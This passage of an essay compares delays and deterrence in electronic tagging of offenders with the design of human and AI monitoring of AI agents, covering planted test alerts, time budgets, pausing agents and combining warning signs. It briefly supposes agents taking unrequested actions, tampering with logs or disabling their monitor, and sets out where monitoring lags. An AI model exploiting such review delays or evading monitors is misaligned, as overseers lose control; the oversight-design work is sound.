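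Becker and colleagues spread the tests out instead, mixing 50 planted targets with feedback into the ordinary pictures. In their eye-tracking experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false reports. In another experiment, people looked for two different letters, and the researchers sometimes planted only one of them. Detection of that letter improved most, while detection of the other letter didn't improve. Airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to train and assess screeners, and these results suggest that the fakes may also help screeners find real weapons, provided the fakes look like the real ones.

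Chen and Howe hoped that planted cases could replace the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in Victoria, Australia. Their volunteers searched for letters and then for blurred discs that resembled tumours. With planted cases, a single reader found more targets than double reading did, but also made more false reports and was not convincingly better at telling targets from non-targets. In the first experiment, readers given planted cases took 22.8 seconds to clear a picture without a target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

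### AI reviewers and the human decision

An AI reviewer doesn't tire, so it avoids the wandering attention and habitual answers that cause many human misses. This makes it a good choice for reading most of what an agent does. But when breaches are rare, a large share of its alerts will still be false, and it may share blind spots with the agent.

An AI reviewer also often leaves the decision to a person. In Yan's experiment, the reviewer referred every unrequested action to a person, but people still approved 46% of them. Blocking all ten referred actions would have stopped every unrequested one, but also three that the user's tasks required. That trade-off is probably worthwhile only for actions that could do lasting damage.

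Filtering makes harmful actions less rare in what reviewers see. At a false-alert rate of 0.01%, about one in 12 of the invented company's alerts is true. Reviewers would be much better off than if they read raw logs, but true alerts would still be about as rare as the targets were when Fleck and Mitroff's participants missed 19% of them instead of 10%.

People may also look less carefully once they know that software has already checked. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance on automation as a recognised cause of bad outcomes. Dixon's students caught most of what the miss-prone aid missed, but they knew it was unreliable and had the gauge in front of them. An AI reviewer that misses only one harmful action in six gives people much less reason to look for themselves. Watching the agent directly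 also has drawbacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a study of people overseeing agents that operate on-screen interfaces, and reports that oversight helped people avoid manipulative designs but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Designing human review of AI agents

A company should plant harmful-looking actions among the alerts its reviewers receive, and make sure that approving one has no effect. Suppose the invented company adds 20 a day to the 110 or so alerts it gets at a false-alert rate of 0.01%. The share of alerts that reviewers should block would rise from 9% to 23%, and reviewing the added alerts would take an extra hour a day at three minutes each. After 100 tests, a measured detection rate of 80% would be accurate to within about eight percentage points. The tests should cover every serious kind of harm, especially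 kinds the company has never seen, because reviewers may not get better at finding kinds that are never planted. The company should also count how often reviewers block harmless actions, because they may simply start blocking more of everything.

Approval of an irreversible action should take effect only after a short delay, during which the reviewer can withdraw it. Fleck and Mitroff's participants corrected themselves during the next picture, usually within seconds, so even a ten-second delay might catch some reflex approvals. The delay won't help a reviewer who has misunderstood the action. For the most damaging actions, the company could require approval from someone other than the user who set the task, because that user wants the task finished.

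We shouldn't assume that these effects would be the same size for people monitoring AI agents. Most of the participants were volunteers looking for simple shapes, such as a letter T, that they could recognise on sight, and they often looked for only a few seconds at a time. An agent's action may look harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent did an hour earlier. Radiologists are a better comparison because they are experts, but they too judge what is in an image. Security analysts, who investigate alerts about computer logs, would be closer still. A company could plant test alerts in their queue, much as the researchers planted mammograms in the hospital's.

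## Case inquiries: the time between an alert and a response

A reviewer who recognises a dangerous alert still has to reach someone with the power to act, and that person has to act before the harm is done. Agencies rarely measure how long this takes. The most detailed timelines come from cases where a wearer committed or is accused of a serious crime, because officials and reporters then go back through the logs.

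### Four parts of response time

Response time has four parts. Detection lasts from the breach to the alert. Notification lasts until the alert reaches someone who can decide how to respond, including any time in a queue. Decision lasts until that person chooses a response, and action lasts until the response takes effect, for instance when police find the wearer.

Shortening one part of the delay usually doesn't shorten the others. A better strap sensor speeds up detection, and a night shift speeds up notification, but neither helps if the alert sits for days with an officer who hasn't decided what to do. Quick penalties may also deter wearers who learn to expect them, but the cases below concern whether anyone could have stepped in before the crime.

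### Syracuse, 2013

Federal probation officers in Syracuse asked not to hear about alerts shorter than five minutes, because alerts went off when a tag knocked against something. In March 2013 a man facing child pornography charges removed his tag before committing a rape and a murder. The tag raised an alert, but the monitoring company took almost five hours to notify the officers, according to Fox News. The officers' instruction probably caused much of this delay in notification.

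A much longer delay came before that night. The man's tag had produced 46 tamper alerts in nine weeks. An official review quoted by the Associated Press found that officers had neither inspected the tag nor noted the alerts in his file. They usually did nothing, and otherwise they told him to "stop messing with the transmitter". They evidently knew about some of the alerts, so the delay over those weeks occurred in the decision stage.

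An inspection would have shown whether the tag was faulty. Replacing a faulty tag would have ended the false alerts, while five tamper alerts a week from a working one would have been good evidence against the wearer. Officers were supposed to check the equipment every month, but a federal judge found that they hadn't, according to the Star Tribune's *Feds fire, demote probation officers monitoring NY man charged with killing woman*. A 2010 audit had already found that officers in northern New York were missing required visits to people on monitoring.

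Faster notification on the night would probably not have been enough. Officers would have learned sooner that the man might be unmonitored, but a tag can't locate someone who is no longer wearing it. In the weeks before, they still knew where to find him.

Thomas Hogan, who directed the federal courts' administrative office, called the five-minute policy unique in the nation. His claim appears to conflict with the finding that officers in 12 of the 94 federal districts routinely ignored short alerts, unless officers elsewhere did so without a formal policy. The Syracuse office dismissed and demoted staff, retrained others and reorganised its monitoring unit.

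Changing the federal record-keeping system has taken far longer. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that a few pilot districts began moving to a new case system in December 2025. Officers who use it must record what they found when investigating each important tamper alert. The courts expect every district to have the system in 2027, 14 years after the Syracuse crimes.

### Colorado, 2013

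The same month, a man on parole in Colorado cut off his tag. Investigators suspect he then killed a pizza delivery driver and the head of the state's prisons. He died after a shootout with police in Texas. CBS News' *Colorado Suspect Slipped Ankle Monitoring Bracelet* uses parole records to reconstruct what officials did.

| Date in March | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14th, 1:54pm | – | The tag raises a tamper alert |
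| 14th, night | Hours | Officials leave him a message to report in two days for a repair |
| 15th | 1 day | He misses his daily phone call for the first time |
| 16th | 2 days | He misses the repair appointment |
| 17th | 3 days | Staff record the missed appointment; the driver is already dead |
| 18th | 4 days | Officers contact his father, who fears he has fled |
| 19th | 5 days | Officers search his flat; hours later, a gunman kills the prisons chief |
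| 20th, morning | Nearly 6 days | The state issues an arrest warrant |

The Gazette reported that no parole officer tried to call him until the 16th, which conflicts with the message on the first night. Either way, the equipment worked. Westword's *Evan Ebel* explains that the alert was almost immediate because he removed the tag at home, within range of its base unit. The contractor told the department straight away, and the department spent nearly all of the six days deciding what the alert meant.

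According to KRDO, the parole director explained the wait by saying that since his release in January the man had called in every day, passed every urine test and attended treatment, and that he had a job and a home. The department received 817 tamper alerts a month from about 1,500 tags, and a faulty device could cause one, so it was reasonable to think that this alert was probably false. The man's good conduct also made it more likely that the alert was false, but it did not reduce the danger if the alert was real. Parole officials had estimated a two-in-three chance that he would commit another crime, and had put him on the most intensive level of supervision.

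The missed phone call should have changed the officers' minds. Suppose 2% of tamper alerts mean the wearer has removed the tag, and 90% of people who remove it miss their next daily call, compared with 5% of everyone else. The missed call then raises the probability of removal from 2% to 27%. These percentages are invented, but 5% is high for someone who hadn't missed a call in six weeks. The department knew about both the alert and the missed call by the end of 15 March but didn't contact his father until the 18th.

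Colorado had let each officer decide how quickly to respond to alerts. Within weeks of the killings, it began requiring officers to respond to tamper alerts within two hours. The state's 212 parole officers handled about 15,000 alerts of all kinds a month, or about 70 each, and a two-hour limit on all of them would have been very hard to meet. Tamper alerts came to only about four per officer per month, so the rule was manageable on average. But somebody had to be available at night, and officers with high-risk parolees were already supervising 35 instead of the recommended 20.

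If an officer had gone to the flat on the first evening and found the tag cut, the state could have issued a warrant at least a day before the first killing, though police would still have had to find him.

### Chicago, 2025

Federal prosecutors say that on 17 November 2025, a man wearing an electronic tag while awaiting trial for battery set a woman on fire on a Chicago train. She suffered severe burns. The Circuit Court of Cook County promised to review all the actions taken in his case, and its new chief judge, Charles Beach, set up a committee on how agencies communicate about violations. According to the court's *Chief Judge Beach Announces Committee to Strengthen Electronic Monitoring Communication Processes*, the committee was to examine the process in general. Judicial conduct rules barred the court from discussing the facts of a pending case, and its announcements in January and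 May 2026 set out new procedures but did not describe how staff had handled this man's alerts. The public timeline comes mainly from monitoring logs filed in court.

Those logs record violations on several days from 9 November onwards, some marked as "escalated alerts" for long or serious breaches, according to Fox News (2025). *Family IDs woman set on fire on CTA* (Cauguiran, 2025) reports that a curfew alert went out just after noon on the 17th. The attack happened at about nine that evening. It was a Monday, and his schedule allowed him out only on Saturdays, Sundays and Tuesdays.

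The monitor had detected a breach about nine hours before the attack, but the court's rules didn't require anyone to act that quickly. A violation still counted as major only after 48 hours, and staff then had 72 hours to report it to the prosecutor and the court. Staff held lesser alerts until the next court date. Pretrial officers, who had no power of arrest, could involve the police only if there was a clear threat to public safety.

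The court had already paused a faster route, which was to send escalated alerts to the prosecutors' office, after the office raised concerns about the number of them. The court's pretrial division was receiving about 8,500 alerts a week. Too many alerts can thus slow a response even when no reviewer is tired or careless, because agencies stop passing them on.

When the court lowered the threshold to three hours in January 2026, it also promised that a judge would review major violations within 24 hours. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Circuit Court Strengthens Electronic Monitoring Oversight and Response Protocols* adds that the sheriff's office had agreed to serve the resulting warrants faster. Under these rules, an absence that began at noon on 17 November would have become a major violation at 3 p.m., but a judge might not have reviewed it until 3 p.m. the next day, 18 hours after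 the attack.

The new rules would more likely have helped by catching the earlier breaches. If one of those lasted three hours, he could have been in front of a judge up to a week before the attack. The judge might still have released him, as another judge had in August over prosecutors' objections. It also isn't certain that he was away from home continuously on the 17th. Miller (2026), in *Roundup*, quotes a CBS Chicago report that it was unclear whether he had been in violation for three hours at the time of the attack.

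Even when decisions get faster, delay can also remain in the action stage. In May 2026 CBS News reported that a man accused of killing a Chicago police officer was already absent without leave from monitoring when he allegedly robbed a shop the month before. Police arrested him after the robbery, and he allegedly shot the officer at a hospital. By then the three-hour threshold had been in force for months. Someone still has to find each absent person, and Baichwal counted 244 of them in May. The Circuit Court of Cook County was still working with the sheriff on how quickly officers carry out warrants.

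### Contract deadlines in England and Wales

Serco's contract sets deadlines for sending notifications but not for what happens after them. The contract groups breaches into 24-hour windows that run from 7am to 6:59am. Serco must send a notice by 10am, three hours after the window closes, and the full breach pack by noon the next day.

If a defendant on a 7pm to 7am curfew is out at 9pm on a Monday, the police should have a notice by 10am on Tuesday, 13 hours later, and the pack by noon on Wednesday, 39 hours later. Serco has 53 hours to deliver the pack after a breach at the start of a window, and 29 hours after one at the end. Breaches of this curfew always fall in the second half of the window, so the limit for them is between 29 and 41 hours.

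A daily window suits a service that prepares evidence for a hearing, since one evidence pack can cover three trips out of the house, but it is poorly suited to interrupting any of those trips. The National Audit Office found that some of the people involved expected the police or probation to act immediately after a breach, which the contract was not designed to achieve.

Serco is now usually faster than its contract requires. In February 2026, packs took an average of 20 hours from the tag alert. That is a large improvement on the year to July 2025, when in most months Serco sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the times that now apply. But at that speed, the defendant's pack would arrive at five on Tuesday afternoon, long after Monday night's curfew had ended.

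The prison and probation service doesn't routinely report how long the police and other officials take to respond to a breach, or how many breaches get any response, and the police have no target to meet. The police process that the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates followed in their inspection ends when the force tells Serco its decision, which can happen before anyone has looked for the wearer. In probation, administrators must prompt an officer if nobody has recorded an outcome after five days, about as long as officials in Colorado took to search the parolee's flat.

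Sending information sooner can also make it less useful. Police told the auditors that early notices used to lack the detail they needed to re-arrest someone, though this had improved. Probation staff, by contrast, found the packs long and hard to interpret. Sending two messages is a sensible solution, provided the first contains enough to act on: who is missing, since when, and how dangerous they are.

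### Watching around the clock

Nobody had been watching for tag removals at night in Harris County, Texas, but on 26 October 2026 county commissioner Adrian Garcia announced that training for 24-hour monitoring had started. Wallace (2026), in *New 24/7 monitoring going into effect for Harris County suspects*, reports that the announcement came amid two high-profile cases in which suspects had reportedly cut off their tags. Four days earlier, Wallace (2026), in *Another high-profile defendant accused of ditching GPS ankle monitor*, had described a man on a $100,000 bond for sexual assault who allegedly abandoned his tag and headed for the border.

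Limited office hours can add long delays. When the Associated Press surveyed agencies in 2013, state officers in Kentucky and Ohio responded to alerts only during business hours. An office open from eight to five on weekdays covers 45 of the 168 hours in a week. If alerts arrive evenly through the week, the average alert waits over 14 hours for the office to open, and an alert that arrives just after closing time on Friday waits 63 hours. Curfew alerts would wait longer than average because most curfews are at night.

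Staffing a single desk around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Small programmes can share a desk, as some districts in New Mexico do, or hire a company, though hiring a company doesn't guarantee a quick response. After an Easter Sunday shooting in Apopka, Florida, a private monitoring company took six hours to notify anyone that the suspect had removed his tag and disappeared.

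Night staff would have helped most in Apopka, where the delay was in notification. They would have helped much less in Colorado, where the department received the alert within minutes. In Orange County, Florida, they would have seen few alerts because officials had muted most of them. Harris County will also need to give its new staff a rule for which alerts to act on and a way to get a warrant overnight.

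### Cases chosen for their outcomes

As with the muted alerts in Florida, we know of these delays because somebody died or was severely injured. These cases leave out all the alerts that no harm followed. Colorado's 817 tamper alerts a month add up to about 9,800 a year. If one of those preceded a murder, an officer who assumed each time that no murder would follow would have been wrong about once in 9,800 alerts. This explains how a reasonable person might leave an alert for days, though it doesn't excuse doing so.

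The missing denominator also makes warning signs hard to judge. The Chicago suspect broke his curfew several times in nine days, which looks ominous in hindsight. Cook County gets more than 400,000 alerts a year, and many other wearers may have broken curfew as often and harmed nobody. Without knowing how many, we can't say whether several breaches in nine days are a useful reason for an arrest, or whether such arrests would mostly be of people who were working late.

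Timothy Evans, Beach's predecessor, made a related point about people released before trial. He argued in the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Criticism about Bail Reform and the Use of Electronic Monitoring* that looking at tragic cases in isolation encourages speculation. Evans had an interest in the argument because he was defending bail reform, but he was right about the statistics.

Hindsight also makes the delay look like the main cause. The Colorado parolee was free partly because a judge hadn't specified that his second sentence should follow the first, so he was released up to four years early. Supporters of tagging told the Associated Press that many people accused of violence while tagged would have been free anyway, and much harder to monitor without a tag.

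These cases are therefore good evidence of where delays can occur, but not of how often they occur or how many crimes a faster response would prevent. To measure that, an agency would have to time all four parts for a random sample of alerts, including those that turned out to be unimportant.

### A time budget for AI agents

An operator can set a time budget for each kind of action an AI agent takes, which is how long people have to stop or undo the action before the harm becomes permanent. That time has to cover detecting the problem, notifying someone, deciding what to do and doing it. Delays that are tolerable when monitoring a person under curfew quickly use up the budget for an agent that acts every ten seconds.

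| Delay | Example from tagging | Actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Shortest alert that Syracuse officers wanted to hear about | 30 |
| 2 hours | Colorado's limit for tamper alerts | 720 |
| 9 hours | Noon alert to evening attack in Chicago | 3,240 |
| 20 hours | Average time to a breach pack in England and Wales | 7,200 |
| 53 hours | Longest time allowed for a breach pack | 19,080 |

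A review 20 hours later works only for actions that someone can still reverse by then, and even those get harder to reverse as the agent keeps working. If the agent changes a file wrongly and builds on the mistake for the next 7,000 actions, restoring yesterday's copy also discards a day of good work.

The time available to respond to an alert depends on the system around the agent as well as on the action. A company has 30 days to respond to a file deletion if it keeps backups for that long, and no time if it keeps none. Operators can therefore give themselves more time without hiring anyone, by keeping backups that the agent can't touch, holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, or batching payments so that they leave once a day. This will often be cheaper than getting people to respond in seconds.

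### Holding, pausing and reviewing later

When an action leaves little or no time to respond, the monitor has to intervene before a person has looked. It can hold that action for approval while the agent continues with work that doesn't depend on it. This works well when the action is recognisably dangerous in itself, such as a large payment. Pausing the whole agent makes more sense when the suspicion is about the agent, for example because it has interfered with its logs or several odd actions form a pattern. Reviewing an action later doesn't delay the agent, but it can't prevent the action.

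Pausing an agent after a false alert wastes working time. Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds, nearly all alerts about it are false, and each alert pauses it until a person responds. The table gives the share of time it would spend working.

| False-alert rate per action | 5-minute response | 2-hour response | 20-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 58% | 12% |
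| 0.01% | 99.7% | 93% | 58% |

At a false-alert rate of 0.1%, a five-minute response would keep the agent paused for 3% of its time, which many operators would accept. With a 20-hour response, the agent would be idle for most of the day, and the operator would probably switch the pauses off. Responding ten times faster saves the same amount of the agent's time as cutting the false-alert rate to a tenth, so an operator can choose whichever is cheaper. Pausing only for the most serious types of alert reduces the lost time further. Colorado's two-hour rule was manageable for a similar reason, since it covered only about one alert in twenty.

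Pausing an agent can also do damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither database. Engineers can mark safe stopping points and let the agent reach the next one, but that gives a harmful agent time for a few more actions. Waiting for the next stopping point is reasonable when the alert is about poor work, but the operator should stop the agent at once, despite the possible damage, if it seems to be disabling its monitor.

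The operator also has to decide what happens when nobody responds. If a paused agent resumes automatically after an hour, a pause at night only delays it. Keeping it paused until morning loses a night's work, which is acceptable for most tasks. For tasks that can't wait, the operator needs someone on call who can stop or release the agent without asking anyone else.

The Colorado case also supports combining signals automatically. A tamper alert and a missed phone call were in the same department's records for three days before anyone contacted the family. Software can pause an agent when two different warning signs appear within an hour, even if neither would justify a pause alone. The operator would need to test such a rule on ordinary sessions first, because a single fault can produce both signs.

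To find out whether responses fit the time budget, a company should record when the agent acted, when a person received the alert, when that person decided, and when the decision took effect. It should schedule some of the test alerts it plants for reviewers at awkward times, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and record the same information for those. The company chooses the tests in advance, so the results don't have the bias of cases that became known because they ended badly.

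The action stage should be much shorter for an AI agent than for a wearer, because nobody has to search a city for it. But stopping the agent doesn't recall messages it has sent or end programs it has started on other machines, so the stop has to cover those programs too. The decision stage is the most similar for agents and wearers, since engineers will also receive ambiguous alerts about agents that have behaved well for weeks. They may decide faster than parole officers because pausing software is a much smaller step than arresting someone, but we can't tell from the tagging cases how much faster.

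## Field studies of whether tracking deters

A tag can deter its wearer from committing a crime even when officials would respond too slowly to interrupt it. Researchers in several countries have reported results ranging from large falls in reoffending to no effect. Some of that variation comes from the comparison group, which may be people in prison, people on ordinary probation or the wearers themselves a year earlier.

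### Certainty, swiftness and severity

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated offending as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. In a simple version of the model, a person breaks a rule if the gain exceeds the chance of a penalty multiplied by its cost to them. Suppose a wearer values an evening out during curfew at £50 and would pay £1,000 to avoid the penalty. He stays in if the chance of a penalty is 9%, because the expected cost is £90, but goes out if the chance is 4%, because the expected cost is then £40.

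In this version, doubling the severity of the penalty deters as much as doubling its certainty. Real people don't seem to behave that way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. One likely reason is that a harsher sentence mostly adds time in the distant future, which impulsive people hardly consider. Swiftness, the third element of the theory, should matter for the same reason, but the evidence on it is thinner.

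Nagin's conclusion is about apprehension, which means that somebody comes for the offender, so an alert that nobody acts on doesn't count. If a tag detects 90% of breaches but officials penalise only 10% of those it detects, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty is 9%.

| Situation | Breaches detected | Detected breaches penalised | Chance of a penalty per breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 10% | 9% |
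| Better sensor | 99% | 10% | 9.9% |
| Twice as many responses | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Poor sensor, twice as many responses | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Even a perfect sensor would raise the chance of a penalty by only one percentage point, while doubling the response rate would double that chance. An agency that responded twice as often could switch to a sensor that missed half of all breaches and still penalise slightly more of them than before.

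With a 9% chance of a penalty for each breach, a wearer who breaks the rules ten times has a 61% chance of being penalized at least once. But the first penalty comes, on average, at about the eleventh breach, and by then the wearer has had plenty of evidence that breaches go unpunished. With an 18% chance, the first penalty comes, on average, at the fifth or sixth breach.

How often violations are penalized depends on what counts as a penalty. Youle, Rolls and Foster (2025), in *Alcohol Monitoring on Licence*, examined 4,053 confirmed violations by people in England and Wales who wore alcohol tags after leaving prison. Probation officers sent a warning or compliance letter after 38% of violations and started a recall to prison after 6%. The other 56% had no recorded enforcement, although officers may have given some of these wearers a verbal warning. The response rate is 44% if a letter deters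 people and 6% if only prison does. Deterrence also depends on how likely wearers think a penalty is, which interviews can reveal better than enforcement records.

### Tagging compared with ordinary supervision

To see whether tags improve on ordinary supervision, Bales, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring*, compared 5,034 medium- and high-risk offenders in Florida who wore a tag at some point in their supervision with 266,991 who didn't. They counted a person as failing if he or she absconded, or if the authorities revoked supervision because of a broken rule or a new arrest. At any given time, tagged people who were still under supervision were 31% less likely to fail. (This doesn't mean that 31% fewer failed overall. If half of an untagged group had failed by a certain date, a failure rate 31% lower would mean that 38% of a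 tagged group had failed by then.)

Florida didn't assign tags at random, so Bales and colleagues weighted the untagged group to resemble the tagged one on 122 characteristics. Without the weights, the difference was 44%, so almost a third of the apparent benefit came from differences between the people in the two groups. Differences the researchers couldn't measure may account for more of it.

For absconding alone, the reduction was 33%. A tag makes an absence easier to notice, so recorded absconding should rise if wearers behave as before. The reduction is therefore fairly good evidence that behaviour changed. However, the researchers had to abandon their analysis of whether people behaved better only while they wore the tag, because Florida's records often dated a revocation after the tag had come off, even if the violation happened earlier.

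Two newer evaluations cover radio-frequency tags that enforced curfews in England and Wales. Brunton-Smith (2025), in *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring*, matched 10,169 people who wore a tag as part of a community order with 9,932 who had a community order without one. The groups were similar on 51 characteristics, including age, offence and previous convictions. A companion report with the same title (Brunton-Smith, 2025) used court records and added people sentenced between 2014 and 2018.

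| Outcome for people on community orders | Tagged | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Proven reoffending within 12 months, 2016–17 group | 40% | 51% |
| Court reconviction within 12 months, same group | 44% | 49% |
| Court reconviction for offences in the first 83 days, 2014–18 group | 17% | 22% |
| Court reconviction for offences in the year after the order, 2014–18 group | 39% | 38% |

The first two rows cover the same people, but the gap is 11 percentage points in proven reoffending and only 5 in reconvictions. Proven reoffending comes from police records. It includes cautions that never reach a court and leaves out some offences in the court records, many of them driving offences. Brunton-Smith describes the two results as consistent, and they do point in the same direction, but a government that quoted only the first would claim about twice the effect that the court records support. Suspended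 sentences show a similar pattern, with a gap of eight points in proven reoffending and four in reconvictions.

The timing of the offences helps to show what the tags did. Half of the tags on community orders came off within 81 days, and a curfew could last no longer than six months. In the first three months, the tagged group committed 43% fewer offences than the comparison group. In months seven to twelve, when nearly all the tags should have been off, it still committed 21% fewer.

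Either the tags had a lasting effect or the matching missed some difference between the groups. If such a difference explains all of the later gap, it probably inflated the earlier one too, and the tag and curfew together would have cut offences in the first three months by about 28%. The 2014–18 data give some support to this more cautious reading, since the gap in reconvictions had disappeared by the year after the order. That comparison is imperfect, though, because more of the untagged group had reoffended during their orders, and some of them may have been in prison and unable to offend the following year.

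After suspended sentences, the tagged group did have a lower reconviction rate in the following year (30%, compared with 33%). Brunton-Smith suggests that a tag may make a suspended sentence feel more like a punishment, but says it is unclear why the effect would last for one kind of sentence and not the other.

### GPS tags after theft and robbery

A later scheme gives better evidence about tracking because it didn't depend on a curfew. From 2021, people leaving prison in 19 police areas of England and Wales automatically got a GPS tag if they had served a sentence of at least a year for certain theft, burglary or robbery offences. The Ministry of Justice compared their recorded positions with reports of similar crimes and alerted the police to any match. *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025) compared 500 men on the scheme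 with 1,208 similar men who left prison to live in other police areas.

Within a year, 26.2% of the men on the scheme had reoffended, compared with 33.2% of the others. The true difference could plausibly be between two and twelve percentage points. Men on the scheme also committed a third fewer offences on average.

Enrolment was automatic, so officials could not pick the men most likely to behave well. Some selection remained, however. The evaluation excluded men whose tagging order started more than 14 days after their release, often because they had nowhere to live. The same filter could not be applied to the comparison group, which had no tagging dates, so that group may have included more men who were homeless and more likely to reoffend.

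By the end of 2024, the location matches had contributed to about 240 charges or summonses, slightly under 1% of the alerts sent to the police. They may have been more useful for ruling out suspects, and Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that the scheme avoided about 16,000 arrests.

If fear of a location match deterred the men, thefts should have fallen more than offences that the software didn't check, such as drug crimes. But theft made up 39% of reoffences in both groups. Robbery fell from 4% of reoffences to 1%, but the numbers were small. The men may have thought the tag would get them caught for any offence, or they may have changed for some other reason. The scheme had no detectable effect on recalls to prison, formal warnings or general compliance with probation.

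### Alcohol tags

Alcohol tags had no significant effect on whether people released from prison were recalled. Youle and colleagues matched 900 releases with an alcohol tag to 900 without one, and found that 23.7% of the tagged group and 25.2% of the untagged group returned to prison during the period of the order. The true effect could plausibly range from a 5.5-point reduction to a 2.4-point increase. These results are interim because reoffending data weren't yet available.

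Recall is hard to use as a measure of deterrence because a tag may persuade some wearers to stop drinking while exposing others whose drinking would have gone unnoticed, and the two effects could cancel out. Officers started 240 recalls after a tag violation across the 4,961 orders that ended in 2023, so extra detection could be hiding a benefit of up to about five percentage points.

Results are better for drinking bans that courts impose as part of a sentence. The University of Liverpool's *New research examines impact of court-imposed alcohol interventions on reoffending* reports that these bans reduced the likelihood of reoffending by 24–33%. But the Sentencing Academy's *Alcohol Abstinence Monitoring Requirement (AAMR)* reports that in the earlier pilots, most people stayed sober while tagged but reoffending changed little. These results aren't directly comparable with those for people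 leaving prison, most of whom were at high or very high risk of causing serious harm.

### Tagging compared with prison

The studies that most convincingly protect against selection bias compare tags with prison. This bias is a serious problem because judges may tag the defendants who seem least dangerous. The Cato Institute (2021) gives the example of remorse, which could help someone avoid prison and also make them less likely to reoffend whatever the sentence.

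Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013), in *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, avoided this problem by using a lottery in the Province of Buenos Aires, Argentina, that decided which judge was on duty each day. That judge handled everyone the police detained. Some judges often chose tags and others never did. Suppose one judge tags 20 of every 100 detainees and another tags none, and three fewer of the first judge's 100 are later re-arrested. The lottery gives both judges similar detainees, so the 20 tags appear to have prevented three re-arrests, which lowers each tagged person's chance of re-arrest by an average of 15 percentage points.

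Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimated that tagging people instead of imprisoning them reduced re-arrests by 11 to 16 percentage points, or about half the usual rate. An earlier version of their paper (2009) reported the simple difference, with 22% re-arrested after prison and 13% after a tag. *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?* (2019) also relied on the near-random assignment of judges and found a 16-point reduction in reoffending within two years. For people under 30, the reduction was 43 points.

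This is strong evidence for choosing a tag over prison, but it doesn't show much about whether tracking deters. Di Tella and Schargrodsky measured re-arrests after people had left prison or finished with the tag, so nobody was tracking either group. Prison may have made people more likely to reoffend by introducing them to other criminals or making them lose their jobs. Human rights groups have described Argentina's prisons as excessively cruel, so if severity were a strong deterrent, the people who had been in prison should have reoffended less than those who had been tagged.

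### Combining the studies

Belur, Thornton and colleagues found 34 relevant studies and pooled the results of 18 for their 2020 paper, *A systematic review of the effectiveness of the electronic monitoring of offenders*. On average, tags were associated with less reoffending. The effect was statistically significant in studies that measured how quickly people reoffended, but not in those that measured how many reoffended. Four of the 18 studies found significant decreases in reoffending and two found significant increases.

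Sinclair and McAlonan report some of the review's results for particular groups as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 favours tags, and a range that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no effect.

| Group or use of tags | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offenders | 2.41 | 1.66–3.49 |
| Instead of prison | 1.41 | 1.08–1.85 |
| After release from prison | 1.46 | 0.83–2.56 |
| Before sentencing | 0.88 | 0.52–1.48 |
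| High-risk offenders | 1.03 | 0.54–2.10 |

The estimate for people tagged after prison is slightly better than the estimate for people tagged instead of prison, and it misses statistical significance only because it is less certain. The results therefore don't show that tags work instead of prison but not after it. The result for sex offenders looks impressive but rests on few studies. The College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017), which summarises an earlier version of the review, counted three.

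The College of Policing notes that the review couldn't establish why tags worked where they did, because the original studies contained too little information to test the proposed explanations statistically. Only two of the 18 studies assigned people at random. One, a Swiss trial with about 240 people, compared tags with community service. Reoffending was about ten percentage points lower with tags, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The other trial found a short-lived fall in drink-driving among repeat offenders.

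### Trials of swift and certain penalties

The best-known experiment on making punishment certain used drug tests instead of tags. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE). Until then, probationers could often break the rules many times before an officer asked a judge to send them to prison. Under HOPE they took frequent random drug tests, and a failed test or missed appointment quickly led to jail, usually for a few days.

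*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman, describes a trial that randomly assigned 493 people to HOPE or ordinary probation. After a year, 21% of the HOPE group had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47% of the others. The HOPE group failed 13% of its drug tests, compared with 46% for the others.

These results made HOPE famous, and the US government paid for a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported the results in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016). Across the four sites, more than 1,500 probationers were randomly assigned to HOPE or ordinary probation. HOPE did not significantly reduce arrests, except for drug-related arrests at one site. People on HOPE had their probation revoked sooner than those on ordinary probation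 at two sites, and later at another.

One possible explanation is that the four sites already responded to more violations than Honolulu had. Raising the chance of a penalty from 5% to 90% should change behaviour more than raising it from 50% to 90%. Alm's personal authority, which other courts couldn't copy, may also have mattered. Whatever the reason, the replication was larger and covered more places, so it should be a better guide than the original to what a new programme would achieve.

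South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme is closer to tagging. People with alcohol-related offences take a breath test twice a day or wear an alcohol tag, and drinking normally leads to an immediate night or two in jail. Beau Kilmer and colleagues found in 2013 that after counties adopted the programme, repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. Counties weren't randomly assigned, but the study measured arrests across whole counties, so the results don't depend on which individuals joined.

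Swift penalties may work better when the rule is simple and the banned behaviour is closely tied to the crime, as drinking is to drunk driving. A heroin user who passes a drug test can still steal. But none of these trials isolates the effect of responding to violations. HOPE increased testing as well as punishment, so its results can't show what would happen if an agency kept the same sensors and responded more often.

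### Other explanations

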